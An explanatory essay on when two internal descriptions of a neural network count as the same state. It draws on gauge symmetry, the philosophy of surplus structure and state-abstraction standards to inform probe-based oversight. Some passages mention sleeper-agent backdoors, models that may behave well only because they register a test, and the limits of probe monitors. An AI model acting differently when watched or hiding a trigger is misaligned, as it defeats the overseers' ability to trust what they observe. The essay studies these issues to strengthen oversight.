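# Symmetries in an AI's world model: when two internal descriptions are the same state and when the difference matters

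## What a symmetry of an internal description is

A symmetry, in the sense common to mathematics and physics, is a transformation of a description that leaves a stated set of things unchanged. For example, moving the origin of a map changes the coordinates of every point but not the distances between points. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, have many symmetries, because there are endless ways to change the numbers inside one and still get exactly the same behaviour. This matters to anyone who oversees an AI system by looking at its internals. Two internal descriptions that look different may stand for the same state, or they may differ in something the overseer would want to know. Physicists have a similar problem with their theories. They call a freedom of description a *gauge* freedom, and philosophers of physics still argue about which of these freedoms have no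 physical meaning.

### What a network computes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of *layers*. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies and adds the numbers using coefficients called *weights*, usually applies a nonlinear function, and passes the resulting vector on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers in the vectors are called *activations*, and they vary with the input. A network's *representation* of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations it computes for that input at that layer. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the *residual stream*.

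At the end of a language model comes one last linear map, the *readout*. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, write it as a matrix $W$ with one row for each item in the model's vocabulary. Multiplying the final representation $h$ by this matrix gives $z = Wh$, one score per item, and these scores are the *logits*. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities for the next word or piece of a word:

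$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1.

### World models, probes and monitors

An AI system's *world model* is the internal structure it uses to track and predict its surroundings. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) makes this precise with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera $\alpha$ turns the living room into an image, and a network turns the image into motor commands. Let $f_1$ be the first part of the network, and let $\varphi$ be the map that takes the real room directly to the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains a world model if some simple function $g$ can compute that position from the output of $f_1$, so that $\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$. In practice, the two sides only have to agree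 approximately.

The word "simple" does a lot of work here. With no limit on $g$, a sufficiently elaborate decoder might work out the robot's position for itself, and its success would say little about the network. For the same reason Li and colleagues count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could read it directly off the input. (Researchers in reinforcement learning also use "world model" for a whole network that simulates an environment. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) studies two of these, and recalls the better-known case of a transformer trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello, which came to represent the state of the board.)

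Researchers usually find such a reading function by training a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from a representation. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, describes training one by picking a layer, recording the activation vector $x$ for each of a few hundred labelled inputs, and fitting a linear classifier. Its score for a new input is $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a list of learned coefficients and $b$ is an offset. The score depends only on how far $x$ extends along the direction $w$. If $x$ has 4,096 entries, as it does in one of the models Tsatsos tested, it can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score.

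Probes have become a safety tool because they can detect information that a model's output does not state, such as whether a statement is true or a response is deceptive. A probe or similar reader that oversees a running system is called a *monitor*. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers adapted probes from diagnostic tools into safety monitors, and according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), probes now run in production to catch misuse. They add little computation because they reuse activations that the model already computes.

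A probe can read information that the network doesn't use. Li and colleagues imagine a representation in two halves, where one half contains a good world model and the later layers use only the other. Testing whether the network uses the information requires intervening on the representation. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the sentiment of the text. When the experimenters held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones, which shows that the later layers used it.

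### From voltage to softmax

Every point in an electric circuit has a potential, measured in volts. If 1,000 volts were added to the potential everywhere, no experiment could detect the change. A battery with its terminals at 0 and 9 volts is in the same state as one with its terminals at 1,000 and 1,009. Only differences in potential are measurable, which is why a voltmeter has two leads. Adding the same constant everywhere is a *gauge transformation*, a change from one description to another that physicists take to be equivalent.

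The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) defines symmetry as "invariance under a specified group of transformations". A group here is a collection of transformations that includes doing nothing, undoing any member, and performing any two members in a row. The transformations that add a constant form a group. A group sorts descriptions into non-overlapping *equivalence classes*, where two descriptions are in the same class if some transformation in the group turns one into the other. An *invariant* is a quantity that has the same value throughout each class, like the battery's 9 volts. The *quotient* is the result of counting all the descriptions in each class as one thing. People often work with the quotient by choosing one representative from each class, as electricians do when they set the potential of the Earth to zero.

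Softmax has the same kind of freedom, because adding a constant to every logit is a symmetry that leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 10 to each logit gives 12, 11 and 10. This multiplies every exponential and their sum by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so the factor cancels and the probabilities stay the same. Multiplying the logits by a constant is not a symmetry, since doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

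The invariants are again differences. For any two items, $z_i - z_j = \log(p_i/p_j)$, so the gap between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities and vice versa, and the probabilities depend only on these gaps. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), which uses the physics term "gauge" for the freedom to add a constant to every logit, also proves the converse, that two sets of logits with the same probabilities differ only by a common constant. A convenient representative of each class is the set of logits with an average of zero, here 1, 0 and −1.

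The common constant can still matter. Kadav and colleagues subtracted the same vector from every row of a model's readout, which lowers all the logits for a given input by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. But when they rounded the weights to four bits to reduce the resources needed to run the model, the original and shifted readouts no longer gave the same probabilities. For the small language model Phi-4-mini, under simple rounding, the original readout's predictions diverged from the unrounded model's by 1.23, while a shifted readout's diverged by 0.351 (zero would mean identical predictions). Some models lack this symmetry even before rounding. Gemma 4 compresses its logits with a nonlinear function before the softmax, so the shift preserves its predictions only with an added correction. Any device that reads raw logits can also distinguish 2, 1, 0 from 12, 11, 10.

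So whether a difference between two descriptions is redundant depends on what must agree for them to count as the same state. The *standard of sameness* is the stated list of those things. In the softmax example, it contains only the next-word probabilities, computed exactly.

### Weights, representations and the world

It helps to specify what a symmetry is a symmetry *of*. A network has at least three candidates, and a transformation can be a symmetry of one but not of another.

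Most of the mathematical literature is about the weights. A *function-preserving change* is a change of weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the known ones in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, including the softmax shift and large families of changes inside ordinary layers and attention mechanisms. They use *orbit* to mean all the settings that a group of symmetries can reach from one starting point, which is another name for the equivalence class.

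A representation can also have symmetries. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) considers multiplying the final representation by an invertible matrix and changing the readout to compensate. Every activation takes a new value, but the probabilities stay the same. In a numerical check with 100 random changes of this kind, the largest discrepancy in any probability was about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, which is rounding error. The readout shift of Kadav and colleagues differs because it changes weights and leaves the final representation alone. The distinction matters in practice to an overseer because a probe reads the representation, and nothing automatically adjusts the probe when the coordinates change.

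A representation is also about the world, and whether mirroring or relabelling it changes what a machine does there depends on the rest of the machine. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's floor plan is a mirror image of the true one, with every distance correct. If the steering is mirrored too, the robot cleans the room as before. Otherwise, it turns left where it should turn right. Or suppose a household robot's model has swapped the names of the owner and a stranger. This is only a relabelling if the names are also swapped in the face recogniser and the door lock. If they are swapped only in the model, the door opens for the wrong person.

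A symmetry of the world also doesn't guarantee that two descriptions are redundant. In a perfectly symmetrical room, having the robot in the left corner is the mirror image of having it in the right corner, but these are still two different situations. Swapping two people or two corners usually produces a new state too. An exception in physics is the exchange of two indistinguishable particles, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, physicists do not count as a new state.

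### Two ways to be wrong

An overseer comparing internal descriptions can count one state as two, or count two states as one.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that counting one state as two can do real damage. Engineers often shrink a language model by deleting some of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. To choose which heads to delete, they may rank them by the size of their gradients, which measure how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in each head's weights. Kim wrote down a single classifier of film-review sentiment in two ways, related by a rescaling that left its predictions unchanged. Of the 22 heads marked for deletion in each version, four differed. After the deletions, one version was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, which is close to chance. This was the largest gap in 14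 such comparisons, so it should not be taken as typical. But Kim also proves that, under mild conditions, such rescalings can produce any ranking of the heads, which means the ranking depends at least partly on how the model is written down.

Treating two different states as one hides the difference between them. In 1956 T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang pointed out that nobody had tested whether beta decay, a form of radioactivity, respects mirror symmetry, as gravity and electromagnetism do. C. S. Wu and her colleagues ran the experiment soon afterwards and found that it does not. Mirror-image processes that had been assumed equivalent were in fact different, and further tests of gravity or electromagnetism would not have revealed this.

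The same problem arises with networks. Zhao and colleagues distinguish weight changes that preserve the output on all inputs from those that preserve it only on a particular set of data or only on average. An overseer always tests on a particular set of data. Tsatsos mentions "sleeper agents", models that researchers built to behave normally until a trigger appears and harmfully after that. On inputs without the trigger, a sleeper agent and a harmless counterpart may well look like the same state.

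In a more realistic example, a model may represent whether it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds probes for this from 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as a test and once as ordinary use. If the model gives the same answers in both cases, an overseer who looks only at answers will treat the two internal states as the same. That would be a mistake if the model is behaving well because it registers a test. Probes can't be relied on to distinguish the states either. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which studies awareness that a model doesn't put into words, the best of ten probes had a median score of 0.661 across four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

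Counting two states as one is also harder to discover than counting one state as two. Someone who has counted one state as two can correct the mistake by finding the transformation that connects the two descriptions. But people usually count two states as one because the available evidence doesn't distinguish them, and more evidence of the same kind won't either.

This suggests that the overseer should first choose a standard of sameness, since without one nothing counts as redundant. The overseer can then list the known transformations that meet the standard and factor them out, leaving only the quotient to compare. Next, the overseer checks what the system is coupled to, including its monitors, because a change with no effect inside the system may still affect something outside it. The remaining differences need testing one by one, and the available evidence may not be enough to settle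 some of them.

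## Deciding what must stay the same: the debate over surplus structure

A standard of sameness is hard to justify, and philosophers of physics have argued for decades about how to choose one. They often reason from a symmetry of a theory to a conclusion about what exists, and that conclusion depends on what they require a symmetry to preserve.

Their usual example is absolute velocity. Isaac Newton held that space is a fixed backdrop, so every body has a velocity relative to space itself as well as to other bodies. Suppose everything in the universe were moving 10 metres per second faster in the same direction, a change physicists call a *boost*. The distances between bodies and their relative velocities would be the same at every moment. If forces depend only on these relative quantities, Newton's laws hold in the boosted universe exactly as they do in the original. Most physicists and philosophers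 conclude that absolute velocity does not exist.

Baker (2022), in *What Are Symmetries?*, calls this kind of reasoning the *symmetry-to-reality inference*, a name from the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta. One infers that a quantity is not real because it varies between solutions that a symmetry connects, where a *solution* is a complete history that the theory's laws allow. If the inference is sound, the two solutions represent one possibility, and whatever distinguishes them is *surplus structure*, mathematics that stands for nothing in the world. Fletcher (2018), in *On Surplus Structure Arguments*, cites a 1975 work by Michael Redhead for the term. Philosophers now use it in more than one sense. *When scale is surplus* (2021) notes that it can mean structure that one can eliminate from the theory, or that several descriptions represent the same thing. A theory may well be redundant in the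 second sense even if nobody knows how to write it without the redundancy.

Fletcher, following Dasgupta, sets out the argument in steps:

1. The laws L are the complete laws of motion of our world.
2. The feature X varies under a symmetry of L.
3. Therefore nobody can detect X.
4. Therefore X is not real, because we should dispense with undetectable structure.

The last step is a form of Occam's razor, and it holds only if other things are equal. Newton had a good reason to keep absolute velocity. The surface of the water in a spinning bucket curves, which seemed to show that some motion is absolute, and he knew of no theory that explained this without absolute velocity. On this view, giving up absolute velocity became reasonable only later, when physicists found a structure for space and time in which acceleration is absolute and velocity is not. Most of the controversy, though, is about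 getting from step 2 to step 3, which depends on what counts as a symmetry.

### Why not every reshuffling counts

Gordon Belot argued in 2013 that the obvious definition of a symmetry, any transformation that turns solutions of a theory into solutions, is far too broad. Imagine a theory with three solutions, in which a ball stays at rest, rolls left or rolls right. Swapping "at rest" with "rolls left" turns solutions into solutions, so it counts as a symmetry, and a resting ball and a rolling ball would be in the same situation. Some swap of this kind connects any two solutions of any theory, so every state would be equivalent to every other. Read and Møller-Nielsen, in *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*, quote a related complaint of Belot's. Symmetries are normally hard to come by, and some theories are remarkable for having many, but on this definition the number of symmetries would depend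 only on the number of solutions.

None of these philosophers is writing about neural networks, but people could make an analogous mistake there. For any two activation vectors, some transformation swaps them and leaves every other vector unchanged. So finding a transformation between two internal states shows nothing about whether they are equivalent until someone says what else it preserves.

### Formal, ontic and epistemic definitions

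Dasgupta sorts the attempts to repair the definition of symmetry into three families. All three require a symmetry to map solutions to solutions, and each adds a further condition.

*Formal definitions*, which physicists mostly use, add a mathematical condition. A common one is that the transformation must commute with the passage of time. For example, moving a pendulum one metre to the left and letting it swing for a minute has the same result as letting it swing first and moving it afterwards. Formal definitions are precise, and one can check them without deciding what is real. But Baker, drawing on Belot, shows that the obvious versions pick out the wrong transformations. One version requires a symmetry to preserve the Hamiltonian, the function that gives a system's total energy. A boost of 10 metres per second gives a 2-kilogram ball at rest 100 joules of kinetic energy and leaves its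 potential energy unchanged, so this version excludes boosts, the textbook example of a successful inference. Another version uses the Lagrangian, the difference between kinetic and potential energy. It generally excludes boosts too, and it connects all the solutions of the simple harmonic oscillator, such as an ideal weight on a spring, so that a weight hanging still would be in the same state as one bouncing up and down.

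Baker adds that no known mathematical framework covers all physical theories, so no single formal definition could apply to them all. Dasgupta's more basic worry is that a definition can support step 3 only if it guarantees that symmetry-related situations look the same to observers, and it is hard to see how a purely mathematical condition could do that.

*Ontic definitions* add a list of physical features that a symmetry must preserve, such as distance, mass and charge. This handles the case of the reshuffled ball, whose distances from other things change when it rolls. But it threatens to make the inference circular. If the list omits a real feature, some symmetry may change that feature, and we will wrongly infer that it isn't real. Yet anyone who has a complete list of the real features doesn't need the inference. Formal definitions don't entirely escape this problem, since choosing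 between two mathematical conditions requires knowing which gives the right answers about what is real.

Read and Møller-Nielsen think the circle is less vicious than it looks. We can start with a partial list, then look for undetectable differences among the solutions that agree on it. The list can also be revised. Newtonian physicists thought they observed distances in space that didn't depend on a frame of reference, and relativity replaced these with intervals in spacetime or with distances relative to a frame. Read and Møller-Nielsen concede that some circularity remains, which seems tolerable if the list is written down where others can challenge it.

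*Epistemic definitions*, which Dasgupta favours, require a symmetry to preserve what observers can observe. It follows immediately that if X varies under a symmetry, nobody can detect X. But one then has to say what observers can observe, and Dasgupta wants to do this before deciding anything about what the world is made of. One of his suggestions is to use observation sentences, which are roughly those a person would accept or reject on the spot given a suitable stimulus.

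Fletcher doubts that this can work. Take the sentence "My only firecracker went off at event p", where p names a particular point of spacetime. Shifting everything in spacetime moves the explosion to a different point, so the sentence becomes false and the shift is no longer a symmetry. Excluding such sentences requires assuming that people can't observe a point's identity, which is the sort of thing the inference was meant to establish. Fletcher also points out that being indistinguishable to an observer is not an equivalence relation. In a series of greys from black to white, each shade may look the same as the next, even though black and white look different. An overseer who treats activations as the same state whenever they are too close to tell apart will have the same problem, because a chain of negligible differences can add up to a large one.

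Read and Møller-Nielsen raise a different objection, that epistemic definitions make the idea of symmetry redundant. The original question was why symmetries are a guide to reality. If a symmetry is by definition a transformation that nobody can detect, the answer is just that we shouldn't believe in undetectable things, and "symmetry" is another word for undetectability. That answer doesn't explain why the symmetries physicists define without mentioning observers are a guide to anything. Read and Møller-Nielsen prefer to allow many ontic definitions and to find out case by case whether the solutions they connect are observationally equivalent, so that the equivalence, where it holds, is a discovery.

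This charge also applies to oversight, again by analogy. Suppose an overseer defines "the same state" as "the same score from my monitor". Any change that preserves the state is then invisible to the monitor by definition, so its invisibility is no evidence that it is harmless. By contrast, Kim's rescaling is defined without reference to any observer, so the overseer learns something from finding that it preserves the predictions.

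### Stipulation and revision

Baker offers an alternative to the three families, the *stipulational account*, on which a symmetry is part of what a theory asserts. The people who propose a theory say which mathematical differences represent differences in the world, and they may also say which don't. For example, special relativity at first came without a full account of what space and time are, but it plausibly already included the claim that there is no absolute rest.

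An overseer also has to declare some differences irrelevant before fully understanding the system. Such a declaration can be wrong. Physicists took mirror symmetry for granted until Wu's experiment showed that beta decay violates it.

Fletcher builds such corrections into the method. One starts with a workable theory, including a provisional list of what is observable, which determines a set of symmetries. Next, one tests the list. Experiments may show that it is too short, as Wu's did, and surplus structure arguments may show that it is too long. Then one decides whether to treat the states that the remaining symmetries connect as equivalent. When new evidence arrives, one tests the list again. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment *reflective equilibrium*. It doesn't guarantee a unique answer, and Fletcher doesn't claim that it does.

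Fletcher also describes two ways to treat states we have decided are equivalent. We can take the quotient, or we can keep every description and record which ones are equivalent. When it is unclear whether the symmetry is exact, Fletcher leans towards keeping the descriptions, because that is easier to undo. This seems like good advice for comparing the internals of an AI system, where discarding the original activations might destroy the only evidence of a mistake.

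### How far the inference can be trusted

One argument for the inference, from Baker (2022) in *The Epiphenomena Argument for Symmetry-to-Reality Inference*, is that quantities which vary under a symmetry have no effect on how the invariant quantities evolve. In a Newtonian world, for example, the absolute velocity of the solar system makes no difference to the distances between the planets. Baker considers it a serious fault in a theory to posit such quantities.

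Ismael and van Fraassen, in *Symmetry as a guide to superfluous theoretical structure*, connect surplus structure with what people can't measure. In their view, a symmetry reveals surplus structure if it preserves both the laws and every *qualitative* feature, meaning the features that people can tell apart by colour, texture, smell and so on. Read and Møller-Nielsen object that many measurable quantities aren't qualitative. People may perceive no difference between two rooms without Geiger counters even though one is radioactive, but it would be absurd to conclude that the radiation is surplus. They argue that what matters is whether anyone *could* measure the difference.

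Read and Møller-Nielsen don't think that two descriptions count as the same state just because nobody could detect a difference between them. They see nothing absurd in a world with facts that nobody can detect. On the *interpretational* approach to symmetries, one may always treat symmetry-related solutions as the same possibility. Read and Møller-Nielsen instead defend a *motivational* approach, on which the symmetry gives a reason to look for a clear account of what the solutions have in common, and one may treat them as the same only after finding it.

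The most direct attack on a blanket use of the inference comes from Earman, in *Evaluating the Symmetry to Reality Inference*. Earman accepts it for gauge symmetries, and electromagnetism shows why. The voltage discussed earlier is one component of a larger quantity, the four-potential $A_\mu$, from which physicists calculate electric and magnetic fields. The fields stay the same under the change

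$$A_\mu \to A_\mu + \partial_\mu \Lambda$$

where $\Lambda$ is any smooth function of place and time, and $\partial_\mu\Lambda$ is its rate of change in each direction. Now choose a $\Lambda$ that is zero until noon and varies afterwards. The old and new potentials agree completely before noon and disagree later, and both obey the equations. If the potentials were real, the state of the world before noon would not determine what happened next. Treating the two descriptions as one removes the problem. In this case, physicists can also write the theory using only the electric and magnetic fields, whose initial values do determine their future.

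Boosts, rotations and shifts of position apply in the same way at all times, so they can't change the future while leaving the past as it was, and determinism gives no reason to treat them as redundancy. Emmy Noether proved that symmetries of this kind also lead to substantive conservation laws, including the conservation of energy and momentum. Earman asks how such laws could follow from the fact that a theory has more descriptions than it needs.

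Time reversal is a more vivid example. If the fundamental laws are the same forwards and backwards, then a symmetry relates the twentieth century to its reverse. The blanket inference implies that they are the same reality. It would still be true that the Second World War came between the First World War and the Korean War, but not that the First World War came first.

Earman also points to quantities that people measure even though they change under a boost, such as the strengths of the electric and magnetic fields. The combinations $B^2 - E^2$ and $\vec{B}\cdot\vec{E}$ do not change, but both are zero for a plane light wave of any brightness, so a physicist who believed only in these two could not distinguish dim light from bright. Yet an observer can measure the fields with a small test charge, because the observer's motion picks out a frame of reference. A defender of the inference can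 fairly reply that the field strength *relative to that observer* is invariant once the description includes the observer. But then what counts as invariant depends on whether the description includes the measuring equipment.

### Wallace: it depends on the instruments

This dependence is central to Wallace (2019), *Observability, redundancy and modality for dynamical symmetry transformations*. Wallace argues that we can conclude that a quantity that varies under a symmetry is unobservable, redundant or unreal only if we know how the symmetry extends to other systems, especially measuring devices.

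The argument, which both Gomes (2021), in *The role of representational conventions in assessing the empirical significance of symmetries*, and Manero, Muciño and Okon (2026), in *On the detection of absolute velocity in a Newtonian universe*, reconstruct, begins by splitting each state into an invariant part and a variant part. Take two balls on a line, joined by a spring, at positions 3 and 5. The symmetry is to shift both by the same amount. The orbit $O$ of this state contains every arrangement with a gap of 2. Choose one member of the orbit as a reference, say the balls at 0 and 2. The actual state is then the pair $(O, g)$, where $g$ is the shift of 3 that takes the reference to it. Applying a further shift $h$ changes only the second entry:

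$$R(h)(O, g) = (O, hg)$$

Here $R(h)$ means "apply $h$", and $hg$ means "do $g$, then $h$". A further shift of 10 moves the balls to 13 and 15, which leaves the gap unchanged and makes the total shift 13. Shifting the balls doesn't change how the spring pushes and pulls them, so the future of the gap depends on the present gap and how fast it is changing, not on $g$. Gomes quotes Wallace, who calls this "a self-contained dynamics for the invariant degrees of freedom".

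Suppose the system contains its own measuring device, with a pointer and a dial. The reading is the pointer's position relative to the dial, which is invariant, so it can't depend on $g$. Therefore no measurement made inside the system can reveal whether someone has shifted the whole system. If the device is separate, we can treat the target and the device as one larger system. If the symmetry also applies to this larger system, then for the same reason the device can't detect a shift of the two together.

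The conclusion fails if the device isn't shifted too. With a ruler fixed to the wall, shifting only the balls changes the reading from 3 to 13. The position of the balls varies under the symmetry, but it isn't redundant, because it describes where they are relative to the ruler.

The conclusion also fails if the device doesn't share the symmetry at all. Manero and colleagues describe a possible force between two particles, much like gravity, whose strength depends on how fast their centre of mass moves through absolute space. The force obeys Newton's third law and works the same way in every place and direction. A laboratory of ordinary Newtonian matter would have boost symmetry, but an instrument that used this force could break it.

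Gomes also argues that the invariants of the parts don't determine the invariants of the whole. If the balls in one pair are 2 apart and the balls in another are 4 apart, we can't work out from those distances how far apart the pairs are. Describing the two pairs together requires a common convention for positions, which looked like surplus structure when each pair was alone. Gomes argues that a similar problem arises in gauge theories. Structure that is redundant in a description of one system may therefore be needed to connect it to another, which is a good reason not to discard it too early.

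### What may count as a record

Manero and colleagues think that Wallace's argument contains a hidden assumption. Wallace requires the readout of a measurement to be independent of $g$. But why should it be? If absolute velocity is a real property of bodies, a device might record its result in its own absolute velocity. Their example is a head-on elastic collision between a device M and a system S:

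$$v_M^{\text{after}} = \frac{m_M - m_S}{m_M + m_S}\,v_M + \frac{2m_S}{m_M + m_S}\,v_S$$

where $v_M$ and $v_S$ are the absolute velocities before the collision, and $m_M$ and $m_S$ are the masses. If the masses are equal, the first term vanishes and M leaves with exactly the velocity that S had. With M at rest and S arriving at 2 metres per second, M ends up moving at 2. Boost everything by 10, and M ends up moving at 12, which was the velocity of S in the boosted case. The record changes along with the thing it records, as a good record should.

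The usual reply is that nobody could communicate a measurement of absolute velocity. Manero and colleagues recount a version by the philosopher J. T. Roberts, in which Sally detects her absolute velocity and sends the figure to Harry in a letter. Boosting the whole world changes her velocity but not the arrangement of ink on the page, so the letter contains the same figure in the original and boosted worlds and must be wrong in at least one. In their view, this shows only that relative quantities can't record absolute ones. They claim only that Newton's laws and the structure of absolute space don't prove absolute velocity undetectable, not that it can be detected.

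They seem to be right that the restriction on readouts needs a separate justification. *Why gauge?* (2022) endorses Wallace's conclusion, but also says that it holds "under certain assumptions about the measurement process". Read and Møller-Nielsen list one such assumption, that people don't have an "absolute velocity recorder" in the corner of their visual field. This assumption is very safe, but it comes from general scientific knowledge, not from Newton's laws. Both sides can agree on the narrower claim that a quantity which varies under a symmetry leaves no trace in records that the symmetry preserves.

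For an AI system, the narrower result is the useful one because an overseer can list the records that exist. In the softmax example, adding the constant changes the raw logits in a log but not the exact probabilities.

In physics, it is usually reasonable to presume that a symmetry of the laws covers the measuring instruments, because a voltmeter or a clock is made of the same kind of matter as the things it measures and obeys the same laws. This presumption doesn't carry over to a network probe. The probe's coefficients stay fixed when the model's coordinates change, so someone has to check whether a symmetry of the network extends to the probe.

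A claim that a difference is redundant should therefore state what counts as the same and what we can observe. "These two models are the same" is too vague to test, but "these two models give the same next-word probabilities for every input, in exact arithmetic, and we observe only those probabilities" can be proved or refuted. A difference that is redundant under these assumptions may matter once an engineer rounds the weights, which departs from exact arithmetic, or attaches a probe to an inner layer, which lets us observe more than the probabilities.

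## Choosing when two states of a world model count as one

A world model is useful for what it implies about the future, so an obvious standard is to count two internal states as one if they have the same implications. Computer scientists have several exact versions of this standard, which differ in how much about the future has to agree. A coarser version merges more states, which makes a system simpler to describe but may ignore a difference that an overseer needs.

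### The same futures

The finest standard considered here is *predictive equivalence*. Let $h$ and $h'$ be two histories, meaning everything a system has observed so far on two occasions. They are predictively equivalent if every continuation $w$, however long, has the same probability after both:

$$\Pr(w \mid h) = \Pr(w \mid h') \quad \text{for every } w$$

Researchers in computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, call each resulting class of histories a *causal state*. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) uses the term "canonical state". This standard discards only how the system got to where it is. If a taxi's past route has no bearing on what happens next, all routes to a given corner count as one state.

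The words "however long" are essential. Suppose a process can be in state A or state B. Both emit 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, but the token after that is always 1 for A and always 0 for B. The two-token continuations then have these probabilities:

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

A and B give the same probabilities for the next token but opposite predictions for the token after it, so comparing only next-token probabilities would wrongly treat them as one state. They are two states even though exchanging 0 and 1 turns A into B, which makes them mirror images, like the robot in the left corner and the robot in the right corner.

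A coarser standard treats two histories as equivalent whenever the same continuations are permitted after both. It comes from the theory of formal languages, where a *language* is a set of permitted sequences, such as the legal games of chess. By the *Myhill–Nerode theorem*, if there are finitely many classes of equivalent histories, those classes are the states of the smallest machine that recognises the language.

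This standard ignores probabilities. It separates A from B because 01 is possible only from A. But suppose the second token were 1 from A and 0 from B only 99% of the time. Every two-token sequence would then be possible from both, so A and B would count as one state, even though a forecaster would need to tell them apart to predict the second token well.

### The same rewards, values or best action

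When a system acts, researchers often describe its surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, the actions available in them, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the expected reward $R(s,a)$ for that step. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) ranked five standards for merging states, from finest to coarsest. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews the same five.

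The finest is *bisimulation*. Two states $s$ and $t$ belong to the same class if, for every action $a$ and every class $C$,

$$R(s,a) = R(t,a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid t,a)$$

In words, each action brings the same reward now and the same chances of ending up in each class afterwards. This discards anything that never affects a reward, such as the colour of a wall. If a system observes its rewards, two histories with the same futures under every course of action also satisfy this condition, so bisimulation is the coarser standard. (For hidden states the order can reverse, because bisimulation also compares the hidden steps in between.)

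The other four standards compare total rewards. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. One standard merges two states if these values agree for every action and every policy. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, this standard discards the timing of rewards, such as whether a reward of 1 comes now or a step later. A coarser standard requires agreement only for $Q^*$, the values under the best policy, so it can merge states in which a worse policy would earn different total rewards.

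States A and B show the difference. Suppose an agent sees which state it is in, guesses the next two tokens one at a time, and earns 1 for each correct guess. Any first guess earns 0.5 on average, and an optimal agent always gets the second right. So $Q^*$ is 1.5 for either first guess in both states, and A and B count as one. But the policy "always guess 1" earns 1.5 on average from A and 0.5 from B, so the finer standard separates them, as does bisimulation.

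Merging A and B is safe for an agent that can look at the full state again before its second guess. An agent that remembers only the merged state can't later tell A from B, because the first token has even odds in both states. It gets the second guess right half the time, and its expected total falls from 1.5 to 1.

The two coarsest standards compare states by their best actions. The finer of these merges states that share a best action with the same value, so it discards what the other actions would do. The coarser merges any states that share a best action, so it also discards that action's value.

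Merging states by either of the two coarsest standards can hide a danger. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork where the left corridor is clear and the right one contains either empty boxes blocking the way or a kneeling person. Going left is best in both cases, with a value of 10. Going right has a value of 4 with the boxes, which the robot can push through, and −1,000 with the person. Both standards merge the two situations because they share a best action with the same value. If someone later closes the left corridor, a system that kept only the merged state will have no reason to avoid the right one.

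Comparing $Q^*$ separates the two situations only because the designer included the person's safety in the reward. If the reward depends only on delivery time, and hitting the person delays the robot as much as hitting the boxes, going right has a value of 4 in both situations, and even bisimulation may merge them. Predictive equivalence would still keep them apart if the robot's cameras can distinguish a person from a box.

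### What transformers keep apart

Training scores a language model on its next-token predictions, so one might expect it to merge states like A and B. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found that small transformers can keep such states apart. They used sequences from *hidden Markov models*, processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal observer of such a process has a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If $\eta$ is the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after token $x$ it becomes

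$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Histories with the same belief state are predictively equivalent.

Shai and colleagues worked out the correct belief state for each input and fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to these belief states. For a process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. Using the map, they found a close copy of this fractal in a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional residual stream. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern disappeared.

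In that process, though, different belief states also give different next-token probabilities. A second process emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. After a first bit of 0, the next two are 00 or 11, and after a first bit of 1, they are 01 or 10. The next bit is random in both cases, but no pair can follow both first bits. This process has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. Distances between belief states closely matched distances between the transformer's representations of them ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match). Distances between next-token probabilities matched the representation distances poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$).

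These belief states could be recovered only from all the layers together, not from any single layer. The last layer only has to produce the next token, so it can lose information that matters for later tokens. An overseer who compares only last-layer representations may therefore count two states as one when their representations differ in other layers.

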